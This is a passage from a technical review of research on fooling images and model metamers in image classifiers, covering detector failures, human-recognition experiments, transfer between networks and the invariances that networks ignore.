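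Feature distances can also fail on much simpler images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built "unit tests" for out-of-distribution detectors from synthetic images that any good detector should reject. They set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector then accepted every plain black, white and grey image. The same detector on a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset accepted none of them. The Mahalanobis detector and two other feature-based methods each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A detector that accepts a plain black image may well accept SPOOF's images too, since they are more than 96% untouched black canvas.

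Measuring feature distance in the same network used for the search is partly circular. A logit is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's features, so a search that raises the logit moves those features towards the chosen class. A model metamer is the extreme case, because its distance from a natural image at the matched layer is close to zero by construction. The features of a separately trained network are better for measuring distance.

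Detectors that use the classifier's own confidence can't catch successful fooling images, which are optimised to produce high confidence. They are weak even on unoptimised images. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images, and on average more than 60% of the outliers passed as well. On pictures of striped textures, the detectors did no better than chance. Part of that result may come from the test set, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the "striped" pictures often show zebras, which are an ImageNet class. They checked 400 random images from each of several popular test sets and found objects from ImageNet classes in 59.5% of those from Places and 25.6% of those from the textures set. Some of the apparent errors on these sets may therefore be correct classifications.

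### Why density scores mislead

A generative model can give a higher $P(x)$ to house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, and it favours plain images even more strongly. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* reports scores in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a more probable image. A model trained on CIFAR10 gave these averages:

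| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10 test photographs | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |

The first two rows differ by 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number about $2^{3300}$ times the probability of a typical photograph from its test set. Averaging five models did not correct this. House numbers scored higher because their pixel values have roughly the same average as those of the photographs but vary less around it, which places them in the middle of the distribution. Moving an image's pixels towards grey raised its likelihood for the same reason.

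Newer models have a similar bias. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for high-density images and found blurry and cartoon-like pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. Estimated density also tended to be higher for images with smaller JPEG files, which contain less detail. A density score would probably flag coloured static, but it could be higher for a smooth fooling image than for a real photograph.

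The typicality test also rejects images whose likelihood is unusually high. However, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on faces assigned CIFAR10 images likelihoods that overlapped with those of the faces, so no threshold could reliably separate the two sets.

A perfect density model would not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number in place of an image. Ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and outliers follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the ordinary data, $P(x)$, is the same at 2 and −2, although outliers are far more common near 2. Ranking points by this density places a random outlier further out than a random ordinary point 86% of the time, while ranking them by value, with higher numbers further out, does so 92% of the time. The best detector depends on where the outliers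 are, and $P(x)$ contains no information about that.

Frequency statistics are a useful additional check because they are easy to compute and don't depend on a trained model. They can detect both noise and plain images, but MACO shows that an image can have a natural spectrum without being close to the training data.

Each of these measures misses some cases, so the best evidence is agreement between several measures that miss different cases. Researchers should choose a detector that was not used in the search and is built on a different network, and should first confirm that it rejects single-colour images and random noise. If it accepts a grey square, its result for a fooling image is weak evidence.

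### Whether people can recognise the image

Nguyen and colleagues called their images unrecognisable without testing this on people, although they noted that some resemble their class, including the images for chain-link fence, computer keyboard and bagel. Gupta and colleagues also called their images unrecognisable and reported no test on people. Several of the classes they illustrate, such as quilt, tile roof and velvet, are mostly texture, so some of the patterned images might be recognisable.

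Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, did test people. They recruited 200 participants online for each of several experiments and told them that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures. In most versions, the task was to guess the machine's label for 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN images. One version instead asked "What is this?", and another used eight images of coloured static. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network:

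| Task | Chance | Mean agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between the machine's label and a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Choose between the machine's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Guess the machine's label from all 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Answer "What is this?" from all 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |

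The last two columns show that with 48 labels, about nine in ten participants beat chance, yet the average participant disagreed with the network on nine images out of ten. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with it on as many as half the images.

The scoring rule explains the gap. A person who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 images should match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. The probability of exactly one match by guessing is 37.2%, and the probability of two or more is 26.4%. The rule would therefore count about 45% of random guessers as agreeing with the machine, as Dujmović and colleagues point out. The actual figures of 88% and 90% are far above that, so the agreement is real, but they don't measure how strong it is.

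### How forced choice inflates recognition

A simple model shows why the number of options matters so much. Suppose a participant notices only one useful feature of an image, such as its orange colour. The feature fits the machine's label and has a probability $q$ of fitting any other label. The participant picks at random among the labels that fit. With $n$ options, of which all but the machine's are random, the expected agreement is

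$$\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{nq}.$$

If the feature fits half of all labels, so that $q = 0.5$, the formula gives:

| Options | Expected agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 47% | 49.8% |
| 48 | 4.2% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | Not tested |

The four-option result comes from an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues with ten of the same images. The value of one half is only a fit to the first row, and real images differ in how informative they are. Still, the model shows that 74% agreement is possible even when nobody recognises anything. It predicts too little agreement with 48 options, but if people fully recognised three of the 48 images, predicted agreement would rise to about 10%.

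The pattern across images supports this reading. In the 48-label task, Dujmović and colleagues found high agreement between people and the network for a few images that plainly showed their class, such as the chain-link fence. Agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. For three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not the network's.

They then changed the answer options. For an image with a bright orange curve that the network had classified as a volcano, the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can include such a shape. With competing labels like these, participants agreed with the network 28.5% of the time across the ten images, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. Chance was 25% in both cases. The network had chosen each label from 1,000 options, including the competing ones, with more than 99% confidence.

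Competing labels can also make recognition look too weak. The researchers chose them by hand, and an alternative that fits the picture better than the machine's label will push agreement below chance. A study should report results with both random and competing options, since random options give a high estimate of recognition and competing ones give a low estimate.

The choice of images matters as much. Nguyen and colleagues had five images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of them looked most and least like the class. In a new experiment with four random options, people's agreement with AlexNet was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although AlexNet was equally confident about both sets.

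Agreement also depended on how the images were made. Evolved images for ImageNet classes reached about 26% agreement when participants had ten options, but directly encoded MNIST images were at chance. Dujmović and colleagues also produced their own static by following the gradient from random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident. Participants saw three of these images next to photographs of a class and picked the one that contained an object of that class. Agreement was at the chance level of one in three, and was not significantly above chance for any single image. Zhou and Firestone's above-chance result for static came from evolved images, in which they noticed a small, often central, object on close inspection, so it doesn't extend to images made by a plain gradient search.

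The two groups disagree mainly about how to interpret the data. Zhou and Firestone concede that people probably could not identify most of the images without a list of labels. They distinguish between resembling a bagel and appearing to be one, and suggest that a classifier cannot express the difference because it must always pick a label. This is a fair point about the task, but it doesn't explain why the network is 99% confident in one label when people find several equally plausible.

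People can guess a classifier's label for a picture without recognising what it shows, so the most direct test is to ask them what they see before showing them any labels. Dujmović and colleagues collected free descriptions from 20 people in one preliminary study, but only to choose competing labels. A good study would start with free naming, continue with both kinds of forced choice, and include ordinary photographs to check that participants are paying attention.

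### Whether the result is general

A single striking image may depend on a lucky starting point. Repeating the search with different random seeds shows how often it succeeds and how much the results vary. This should be done for every class in the study, including those for which the search fails. Gupta and colleagues do this well, using several seeds for every ImageNet class. They show that each network can be fooled, but they did not test whether an image made for one network also fools another, so their results don't show whether the networks share a weakness.

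Scoring several crops of an image tests whether the classifier's confidence depends on the exact position of the pattern. Nguyen and colleagues averaged their ImageNet scores over ten crops: the centre, the four corners and the mirror image of each. If that average is 99%, every crop scored at least 90%. A score from a single crop doesn't show how the other crops would score.

To measure transfer, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and gave them to a twin with the same architecture and training but different random initial weights. They did this in both directions, with 1,000 images from each ImageNet network and 300 from each MNIST network. The table in *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives these results, with the average of the two directions in brackets:

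| | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks give the same top label | 62.8% and 65.9% (64.4%) | 43.3% and 48.7% (46.0%) |
| Same label, and both at least 99% confident | 5.0% and 7.2% (6.1%) | 27.3% and 27.3% (27.3%) |
| Matching images that score higher on the original network | 95.1% and 98.0% (96.6%) | 88.5% and 95.9% (92.2%) |

The ImageNet twin usually gave the images the same label, but rarely with near-certainty. When the architecture also differed, AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, and GoogLeNet agreed on 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet. Random agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1%.

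The text and the table differ. Both the main paper and the supplement's text describe images that the two networks scored at 99.99% or more, while the table uses a threshold of 99%. The figure of 6.1% applies to the lower threshold, so the share at 99.99% could be smaller. The text also gives 92.18% as the minimum share of matching images that scored higher on the original network, but that is the MNIST average, and the share in one of the two directions was only 88.5%.

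The 6.1% is a share of all the images, not just those that reached 99% on the original network. Many probably never did, since the median confidence in the main ImageNet experiment was 88.11%. If the images in the transfer test were similar, at most half of them started at 99% or more, and at least 12% of those kept that level on the twin, so the loss of confidence is still large but smaller than it first appears.

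AlexNet misclassifies about 43% of ordinary test photographs, so two such networks probably disagree on many of those too. Without knowing how many, it is hard to tell from the 64.4% whether fooling images transfer unusually badly. The figure is also more uncertain than it would be with 1,000 independent images, because images from one evolutionary run often descend from each other and those for related classes look alike.

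Different networks can share fooling images even when transfer between them is low. When the search maximised the average confidence of three networks, after 4,000 generations it had found images averaging at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, so each network must have been at least 70% confident in them. Two of the three had very similar architectures, which made the task easier. Wujunde's constrained "starfish" images also transferred much more often than unconstrained ones, so the transfer rate depends on the search method as well as the networks.

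People may not recognise an image even when several networks give it the same label. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 evolved images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label, with a median confidence of 92.6%. When choosing among competing labels, two randomly chosen networks agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. The researchers had removed images that plainly showed their class, which somewhat lowers agreement between people and networks. Networks that give the same label may also reach it through different internal features.

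### A reporting checklist

| What to report | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The exact network, its preprocessing and its accuracy on ordinary photographs | The network has a weakness, when the program was feeding it wrongly scaled images |
| The starting image and its confidence in the target class | The search created confidence that was there from the start |
| Every class and seed attempted, with the success rate, median and mean | The best image is a typical result |
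| How the researchers chose the images they show | A gallery of striking examples represents the whole set |
| Confidence in the saved file, for several crops | A pattern is robust, when it works only at one position or before rounding |
| Pixel and feature distances, with unseen photographs as a yardstick | An image is near the data because it is plain, or because the search optimised the same features |
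| The image's frequency spectrum | An image is low-frequency because the search was meant to make it so |
| The detector's results on plain canvases, static and unseen photographs | An image is in-distribution because a faulty detector accepted it |
| Free naming by people, then mean agreement with random and competing labels, beside chance | People recognise an image that they can only match to a label by elimination |
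| Transfer to a twin and to other architectures, with labels and confidence reported separately | A quirk of one set of weights is common to all networks, or a shared label means shared certainty |
| Agreement between the same networks on ordinary photographs | Disagreement about fooling images is unusual, when the networks often disagree anyway |

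## Finding what a network ignores by matching its activations

A more direct way to test what a network ignores than maximising its confidence is to record its activations for a natural image, then search for a different input that produces the same activations. Maximising confidence finds features that are enough for a label, but it holds nothing else fixed, so it can't show whether the network ignores a particular difference between two images.

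### What the toy classifier ignores

In the linear classifier with 784 weights of ±0.05, shifting each pixel by about 0.26 in the direction of its weight's sign adds 10 to the logit gap of any picture, as long as the pixel values leave room for the shift. If the gap was 0, the confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.99995. The pattern of weights is therefore sufficient for class A, but the new picture reveals little about what else affects the answer, because a classifier this close to certainty seems to ignore almost everything. For example, a pen stroke that adds 0.3 to the gap would have raised the confidence from 0.50 to 0.57 before the shift, but afterwards it raises the confidence only from 0.99995 to 0.99997.

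The changes it really ignores are those that leave the gap exactly as it was. A change $\Delta$ does this when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i \Delta_i = 0,$$

that is, when it is orthogonal to the weights. This is one equation in 784 unknowns, so the classifier ignores 783 independent directions.

Suppose we want a picture with the same gap as a reference picture $x$, and we start from some other picture $s$. Gradient descent on the squared difference between the gaps can only move along the weights, and it ends at

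$$x' = s + \frac{w^\top (x - s)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

If the reference's gap is 5 higher than the starting picture's, each pixel shifts by only 0.13, and $x'$ still looks like $s$. Starting from static gives static, starting from a drawing of a house gives a slightly speckled house, and starting from the reference gives the reference. The classifier treats all three results as equivalent, so their appearance depends almost entirely on the starting point. Real networks restrict the search more, because a layer may compute thousands of values and the search has to match all of them.

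### Pre-images and excessive invariance

For a network whose activations at layer $i$ are $F_i(x)$, Jacobsen and colleagues call the set

$$\{x^* : F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)\}$$

the pre-image of $x$ at that layer. A pre-image is harmless if people would give everything in it the same label. If it contains inputs that people would label differently from $x$, the network is excessively invariant.

A classifier can score perfectly and still ignore something essential. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the classifier must decide which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point lies on. They tested a rule that computes the point's distance from the centre but leaves out the last coordinate. The rule reached perfect accuracy because one coordinate rarely contributes much to the distance in a space with many dimensions. But if the spheres have radii of 1 and 10, raising the last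 coordinate to about 9.95 moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the rule's answer. A network trained on 500,000 points also reached 100% accuracy and had the same kind of weakness.

Ordinary image classifiers discard information layer by layer, which makes their pre-images hard to compute. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier that discards nothing until the last step. It uses reversible operations to turn an image of $d$ numbers into $d$ output numbers. With $C$ classes, $C$ of these outputs serve as the logits $z_s$, and the classifier leaves the others, $z_n$, unused. Running the network backwards on the logits of one image and the unused values $\tilde{z}_n$ of another gives

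$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}(z_s, \tilde{z}_n).$$

The new image looked like the one that had supplied the unused values, yet the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 ImageNet probabilities as the other image. The classifier was slightly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-18, misclassifying 29.5% of ImageNet validation images compared with 30.4%.

Jacobsen and colleagues also checked whether the weakness was specific to the reversible design. They took a standard ResNet-152 and changed various images over 3,000 gradient steps until their logits approximately matched those of a chosen image. The standard network had the same weakness, since an image could keep its own content while producing nearly the same logits as another image, as with the toy classifier and the house.

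They attribute the problem largely to cross-entropy, the usual training objective. It rewards a network for putting label information into the logits, but once a few features predict the label well, it doesn't reward using the others. In their MNIST network, the unused values were enough to identify the digit. A second classifier trained only on those values misread 0.34% of test digits, slightly fewer than the 0.39% misread from the logits.

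Their remedy trains the network to make this second classifier fail. Changing the unused values then altered a digit's style but not its identity. However, the second classifier's error rate rose only to 27.7%, while guessing would give about 90%. The unused values therefore still contained a lot of information about the digit, although the proof supporting the method assumes they contain none.

In another test, each training digit had an extra pixel whose position gave away its class, but the test digits had no such pixel. The reversible network's error rate on the test digits fell from 57.1% with ordinary training to 34.7% with the new objective. Jacobsen and colleagues report a larger improvement of about 38 percentage points, but they compare against an ordinary ResNet, so that figure also includes the effect of changing the architecture.

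### Robustness that goes too far

Training a network to withstand small changes can make it excessively invariant. Tramèr and colleagues define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that gives image $x$ a different true label. A network that keeps its answer for all changes to $x$ up to some size larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must misclassify some images, but if that size is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, larger harmless changes may still flip its answer. No choice of size avoids both problems, because simple distances between images don't match people's judgement of what an image shows.

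To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them as different digits. For each test digit, their program found the nearest training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and used it to decide what to change. The program did not use any of the networks they later tested. One version could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a black pixel could become 0.4 and a white one 0.6, leaving only a faint trace of the original. At least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 images. An undefended network's label matched the human one on 51% of these relabelled images, while those of five robust networks matched on between 8% and 27%.

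One of the networks they tested had a mathematical guarantee of classifying at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of this size. On the 100 altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On 50 images that a researcher had altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes within the limit never alter the true label.

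Such a network can still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains few ambiguous ones. It can also rely on features that predict the label in MNIST but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the excessive invariance, but networks trained to withstand large changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

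These experiments test only the network's final decision. They don't show which differences its inner layers have already discarded.

### Making a model metamer

Feather and colleagues developed a test that works at any layer of an ordinary network. They make a model metamer, with activations $A'$, from a natural image with activations $A$ as follows:

1. Run the natural image through the network and store its activations at the chosen layer.
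2. Create a noise image with pixel values close to mid-grey.
3. Compute the mismatch $\lVert A - A' \rVert / \lVert A \rVert$ and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Change the noise image to reduce the mismatch. The maximum step length starts at 1 and halves every 3,000 steps.
5. Stop after 24,000 steps and check the match.

If the chosen layer ends in a ReLU, many of its units output zero for the noise image and provide no gradient. Feather and colleagues therefore treat the gradient of that ReLU as 1 everywhere while they search.

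A metamer must meet two criteria to be accepted. First, its activations must match those of the natural image far better than chance, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of training images. This must hold for each of two kinds of correlation and for the signal-to-noise ratio. Second, the network must give the metamer the same label as the natural image. Few metamers that passed the first criterion failed the second.

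These checks matter because an unfinished search can also produce an image that people can't recognise. Among the metamers that passed, the remaining differences in match quality did not predict how well people recognised them.

If a network ignored only what people ignore when they name an object, people would recognise all its metamers. Metamers that people can't recognise are therefore strong evidence of a mismatch, but recognisable ones are much weaker evidence of a match, since a network that simply copied its input would also produce them.

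Feather and colleagues ask people to recognise the metamer but do not require it to look identical to the original. People can see many differences that don't matter for naming an object, so requiring the two to look identical would be an unfair test of a network trained only to name objects.

### What people recognised

The image experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and truck. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then picked its category from 16 icons, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version, people recognised about 89% of the natural photographs.

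For all ten standard vision networks, including five pretrained on larger datasets, people recognised fewer metamers as Feather and colleagues matched later layers, and their accuracy was close to chance at the last ones. Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to them had no reliable pattern. The networks still classified these metamers as accurately as the originals.

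The result also held for two speech networks. Participants heard the networks' metamers of two-second recordings and had to identify the word in the middle from 793 possibilities. Recognition again fell sharply at late layers, where the metamers sounded like noise.

Training with labels did not cause the unrecognisable metamers either. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar activations to different views of the same image. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but recognition at the final layers still approached chance.

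Another possible explanation was that image classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. Training on images with altered textures reduces this tendency, but it did not make the metamers of ResNet50 and AlexNet easier to recognise.

### What made metamers easier to recognise

Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed by an attack, made metamers easier to recognise for every vision network tested. Random perturbations of the same size did not help, so adding noise to the training images doesn't explain the benefit. Metamers from speech networks also improved in most cases, especially when the attack perturbed the output of a simulated inner ear instead of the sound wave. Late-layer metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images or sounds.

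Reducing aliasing also helped. Many networks shrink a layer's output by keeping only some of its values. If a row of pixels alternates between white and black and the network keeps every second pixel, the result may be all white, so the network can't distinguish fine stripes from a white patch. Blurring before shrinking turns the stripes grey, as they would look to a person from a distance. Metamers from an AlexNet with this kind of filter were much more recognisable at intermediate layers but improved little at the final layers.

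Many of the metamers looked like noise, so Feather and colleagues tested whether a preference for smooth images would be enough to make them recognisable. They added two penalties to the search for AlexNet's metamers, one on differences between neighbouring pixels and one on extreme values. To give the penalties a good chance of working, they adjusted the smoothness penalty for each layer, set the penalty on extreme values to the strength that visibly helped most, and also tried search steps 16 times as large. Recognition improved, but less than with adversarial training.

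The smoothness penalty also made the activations harder to match, because the optimisation had to trade one off against the other. At the strongest penalty setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first ReLU layer met the criteria.

A smoothness penalty, like other constraints on a search, only affects which member of a pre-image the search reaches, whereas adversarial training changes the network and therefore the pre-image. So a smooth, recognisable metamer from a standard network is not evidence that the network's invariances have become more like a human's.

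### Why robustness and recognisability come apart

Across 26 vision networks, the more robust ones tended to have more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but mainly because adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Feather and colleagues also compared the AlexNet with reduced aliasing to one whose first stage imitates the primary visual cortex. The two were about equally robust to adversarial examples, but the reduced-aliasing network had much more recognisable metamers.

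A robust network gives the same label to images that people can't tell apart, whereas a network with recognisable metamers gives the same activations only to images that people would label alike. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust, but all images are metamers of each other at its output. Conversely, a first layer that copies the image has perfectly recognisable metamers, but the layers after it may still react to tiny perturbations.

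This also explains how adversarial training can produce more recognisable metamers in Feather and colleagues' experiments and excessive invariance in those of Tramèr and colleagues. The metamer experiments start from noise and match the activations of whole layers. The altered-digit experiments test only whether the top-ranked class stays the same when a digit is changed within a limited distance. Tramèr and colleagues note that their argument implies nothing about the inner layers, and they cite evidence that images with different true labels rarely share logits in robust networks. A network could therefore give different logits to a 3 and an altered 3 that people read as a 5, but still rank the same class first for both.

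### Idiosyncratic invariances

Some invariances, such as those to lighting and position, are part of the task. An invariance is idiosyncratic if one network has it but other networks and people do not.

Two toy classifiers with independently chosen signs illustrate the difference. Shifting each pixel by 0.26 along the first classifier's weights raises its gap by 10, but typically changes the second's gap by only 10/28, or about 0.36. So if we turn static into a metamer of a confident picture for the first classifier, the second will still respond to it as static.

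Feather and colleagues tested for this by giving each network's metamers to the other networks in their study. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50 or its self-supervised versions. Metamers from adversarially trained networks transferred better, and so did those from the intermediate layers of the network with reduced aliasing. These modifications seem to have removed some of the invariances peculiar to individual networks, because merely replacing them with other peculiar ones should not have improved transfer.

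Human recognition of a network's metamers also correlated strongly with other networks' recognition of them, across 219 combinations of vision network and layer. Part of this correlation is expected, because both people and networks should recognise early-layer metamers, which closely resemble the original photograph, and struggle with late-layer metamers that look like noise. Differences between training methods at similar layers are therefore better evidence of idiosyncratic invariance than the overall correlation.

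Individual people might also have invariances that others don't share. Nobody can test this in the same way, because the search needs full access to the system's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that their modifications greatly reduced the invariances peculiar to one network, so a recognition system doesn't need so many. This makes it reasonable to treat them as a defect of the networks, but it doesn't show that people have none.

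### Matching several networks at once

If the unrecognisable part of a metamer comes from invariances peculiar to one network, matching several networks at once should remove much of it, because the input has to lie in the overlap of their pre-images. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by taking a few gradient steps on each network in turn. They matched layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

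At the 80% point, metamers from a set of four convolutional networks (ConvNeXt, AlexNet, ResNet50 and ResNet18) were recognisable, but those from single networks and from a set of four standard transformers were not. Lukas and colleagues are less consistent about adversarially trained transformers. In the introduction they describe the metamers as natural-looking but poorly recognised, but in the results they count all the robust sets among those with recognisable metamers.

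The convolutional result supports the account of idiosyncratic invariance, with two reservations. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition by whether classifiers gave the metamer and the original the same label, and did not test people. Matching four networks also imposes many more conditions than matching one, so a comparison with one network matched at several layers would help show how much of the improvement comes from using different networks.

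The transformer result suggests that networks can share invariances that other observers lack. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They used each of 80 pretrained networks, from 15 architecture families, to predict how two visual areas of people's brains, V1 and hV4, respond to photographs. They then made 9,000 metamers, each of which had to preserve the responses predicted by every network in one family.

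To measure transfer, they compared the responses that other models predicted for the metamer and for its original. An error of 0 means that the predictions are identical, and an error of 1 is the average difference between predictions for two unrelated photographs. The mean error was 0.087 within the family that produced the metamer and 0.413 in other families. Even in other families, a metamer was usually closer to its original than an unrelated photograph would be, but it was far from equivalent.

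Most of the variation in transfer came from general tendencies of the network families. Some families produced metamers that transferred well to most others, and some accepted most metamers from other families. Ono and colleagues split transfer into the part shared by both directions and the difference between directions. These tendencies accounted for about 83% of the variation in the shared part and 91% of the variation in the difference. Adding information about specific pairs of families reduced the error in predicting transfer for new images by a further 6.4%. Poor transfer between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they are especially incompatible with each other.

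The invariances are hard to attribute to architecture alone. Families ranged from 1 to 15 networks, and the larger a family is, the more conditions its metamers must meet. Each model also reduced its network's activations to 256 components before predicting the brain responses, so some of the invariance may come from this reduction.

### How large the ignored set is

Metamers also exist for networks that don't process images. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied graph networks, which classify connected items, such as papers linked by citations. They started from random item features or random connections and changed them until the activations matched those of a real graph. They report extreme invariance in several classic designs. Changes to architecture and training reduced this invariance but did not remove it.

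They also give a formula for the number of independent directions in which an input can change without affecting the output. If the input has $d$ values and $r$ is the rank of the Jacobian, the matrix of all the output's gradients, this number is

$$d - r .$$

The toy classifier's logit gap has $d = 784$ and $r = 1$, which gives the 783 directions found earlier. An ImageNet classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 logits has at least 149,528 such directions. The count is large for any ordinary classifier, good or bad, so a large count isn't enough to conclude that the invariance is excessive.

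People can't easily judge whether two graphs show the same thing, so Xu and colleagues use a score instead. For item features, it combines their similarity to the original, $S$, with the share of items that keep their predicted label, $M$:

$$S M + (1 - S)(1 - M).$$

A successful metamer usually keeps its labels, so $M$ is close to 1 and the score is close to $S$. The score then mainly measures how far the metamer is from the original, which depends partly on the random starting point. It also penalises useful invariance, because two papers on the same subject may have few words in common. The findings show that these networks ignore large differences, but not how many of those differences ought to matter.

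### Searching outwards from a reference

Starting from noise and matching activations shows which parts of the noise the network ignores. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze, which instead searches for images as different as possible from a reference image. These images must preserve the activation of one unit, such as the output for "cup", and the difference is measured at some earlier stage, which can be the pixels, a middle layer or a late layer.

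The method needs no gradients because an evolutionary search adjusts a code of 4,096 numbers, which a separate network trained on natural images turns into a picture. For an adversarially trained ResNet50, pushing the pixels away from the reference mostly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing a middle layer's activations away changed texture and colour, and doing the same to a late layer changed the viewpoint or the number of objects.

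Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images, made from natural photographs, into 12 categories. As in the metamer experiments, people recognised images from the adversarially trained network more easily than those from the standard one. The standard network's images were easier to recognise when the search moved the image away from the original photograph in a late layer rather than in a middle layer or in pixels, while the adversarially trained network showed the opposite trend.

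The trend for the standard network seems to conflict with Feather and colleagues' finding that recognition falls at late layers, but the two experiments treat late layers differently. Feather and colleagues match a late layer's activations to those of the original, while Tausani and colleagues make them as different as possible and preserve only one output unit's activation. The image generator also favours natural-looking pictures. Tausani and colleagues' images from the standard network lacked the usual high-frequency patterns, which they attribute to the generator. As with a smoothness penalty, readable images made this way don't show that unreadable ones no longer exist.

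The search also worked better at some stages than at others. In a related set of runs on the standard network, with synthetic reference images, 87% of the searches that pushed the pixels away ran out of time before meeting the stopping rule for the unit's activation, compared with 6% of those that pushed a late layer away. Some of the difference in recognisability may therefore reflect how well the search worked. That can't explain all of it, because the pixel searches also worked least well on the adversarially trained network, yet they produced its most recognisable images.

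*MAME* (2026) describes a search that stays close to the reference image. The directions of change come from summary statistics of the early, middle and late layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50. Participants see the reference image and the altered image in turn, then one of them again, and say which was repeated. The program uses their answers to adjust the size of the change until it finds the point where people begin to notice it.

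People were less sensitive to changes based on early-layer statistics than to those based on late-layer ones. *MAME* concludes that the network agrees less well with human vision at early layers, whereas metamers suggest that the main disagreement is at late ones. The two results are compatible because *MAME* finds changes that the network responds to but people miss, while metamers reveal changes that people notice but the network ignores. The comparison between layers in *MAME* also depends on its units. It measures each change relative to how much the statistic varies across 1,000 photographs, and a one-unit change may be harder to see at one layer than at another.

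### How the search samples the equivalent inputs

No search examines every input that a network treats as equivalent, and each method favours a different part of the set:

| Method | Starting point | What stays the same | What else shapes the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard metamers (Feather and colleagues) | Noise | All activations at one layer | Very little |
| Matched logits (Jacobsen and colleagues) | Other images | 1,000 logits, approximately | The content of the starting image |
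| Ensemble metamers (Lukas and colleagues) | Grey with slight noise | Activations at one layer in each of several networks | The choice of networks |
| Family metamers (Ono and colleagues) | Noise | Predicted brain responses for all models in a family | The method of predicting brain responses |
| Stretch-and-Squeeze (Tausani and colleagues) | Random codes | One unit's activation, approximately | An image generator and a push away from the reference |
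| *MAME* | The reference image | Its appearance to people | Directions taken from one network |

One image that closely matches a photograph's activations but that people can't recognise is enough to show that the network is invariant to something people use, even if the images weren't sampled fairly. Feather and colleagues make the same point about their overall finding, which is therefore secure for the networks they tested.

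Claims about how common such images are, or which network has more of them, are less certain. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their search may not sample a network's metamers evenly, which could affect comparisons between networks. If one network's gradient leads more directly to noisy solutions than another's, its metamers will look worse even if both networks have the same proportion of recognisable ones. They know of no reason to expect this, but they can't rule it out.

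A fairer comparison would test every network with the same range of starting images, including noise, unrelated photographs and slightly altered copies of the reference, and the same criteria for a successful match. If matching the activations of adversarially trained networks turned noise into something recognisable but left an unrelated photograph's content intact, these networks' advantage would depend on the starting image. If it also replaced much of the photograph's content with that of the reference, there would be a much stronger case that these networks ignore less of what matters to people.

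## How far the results apply to ordinary inputs

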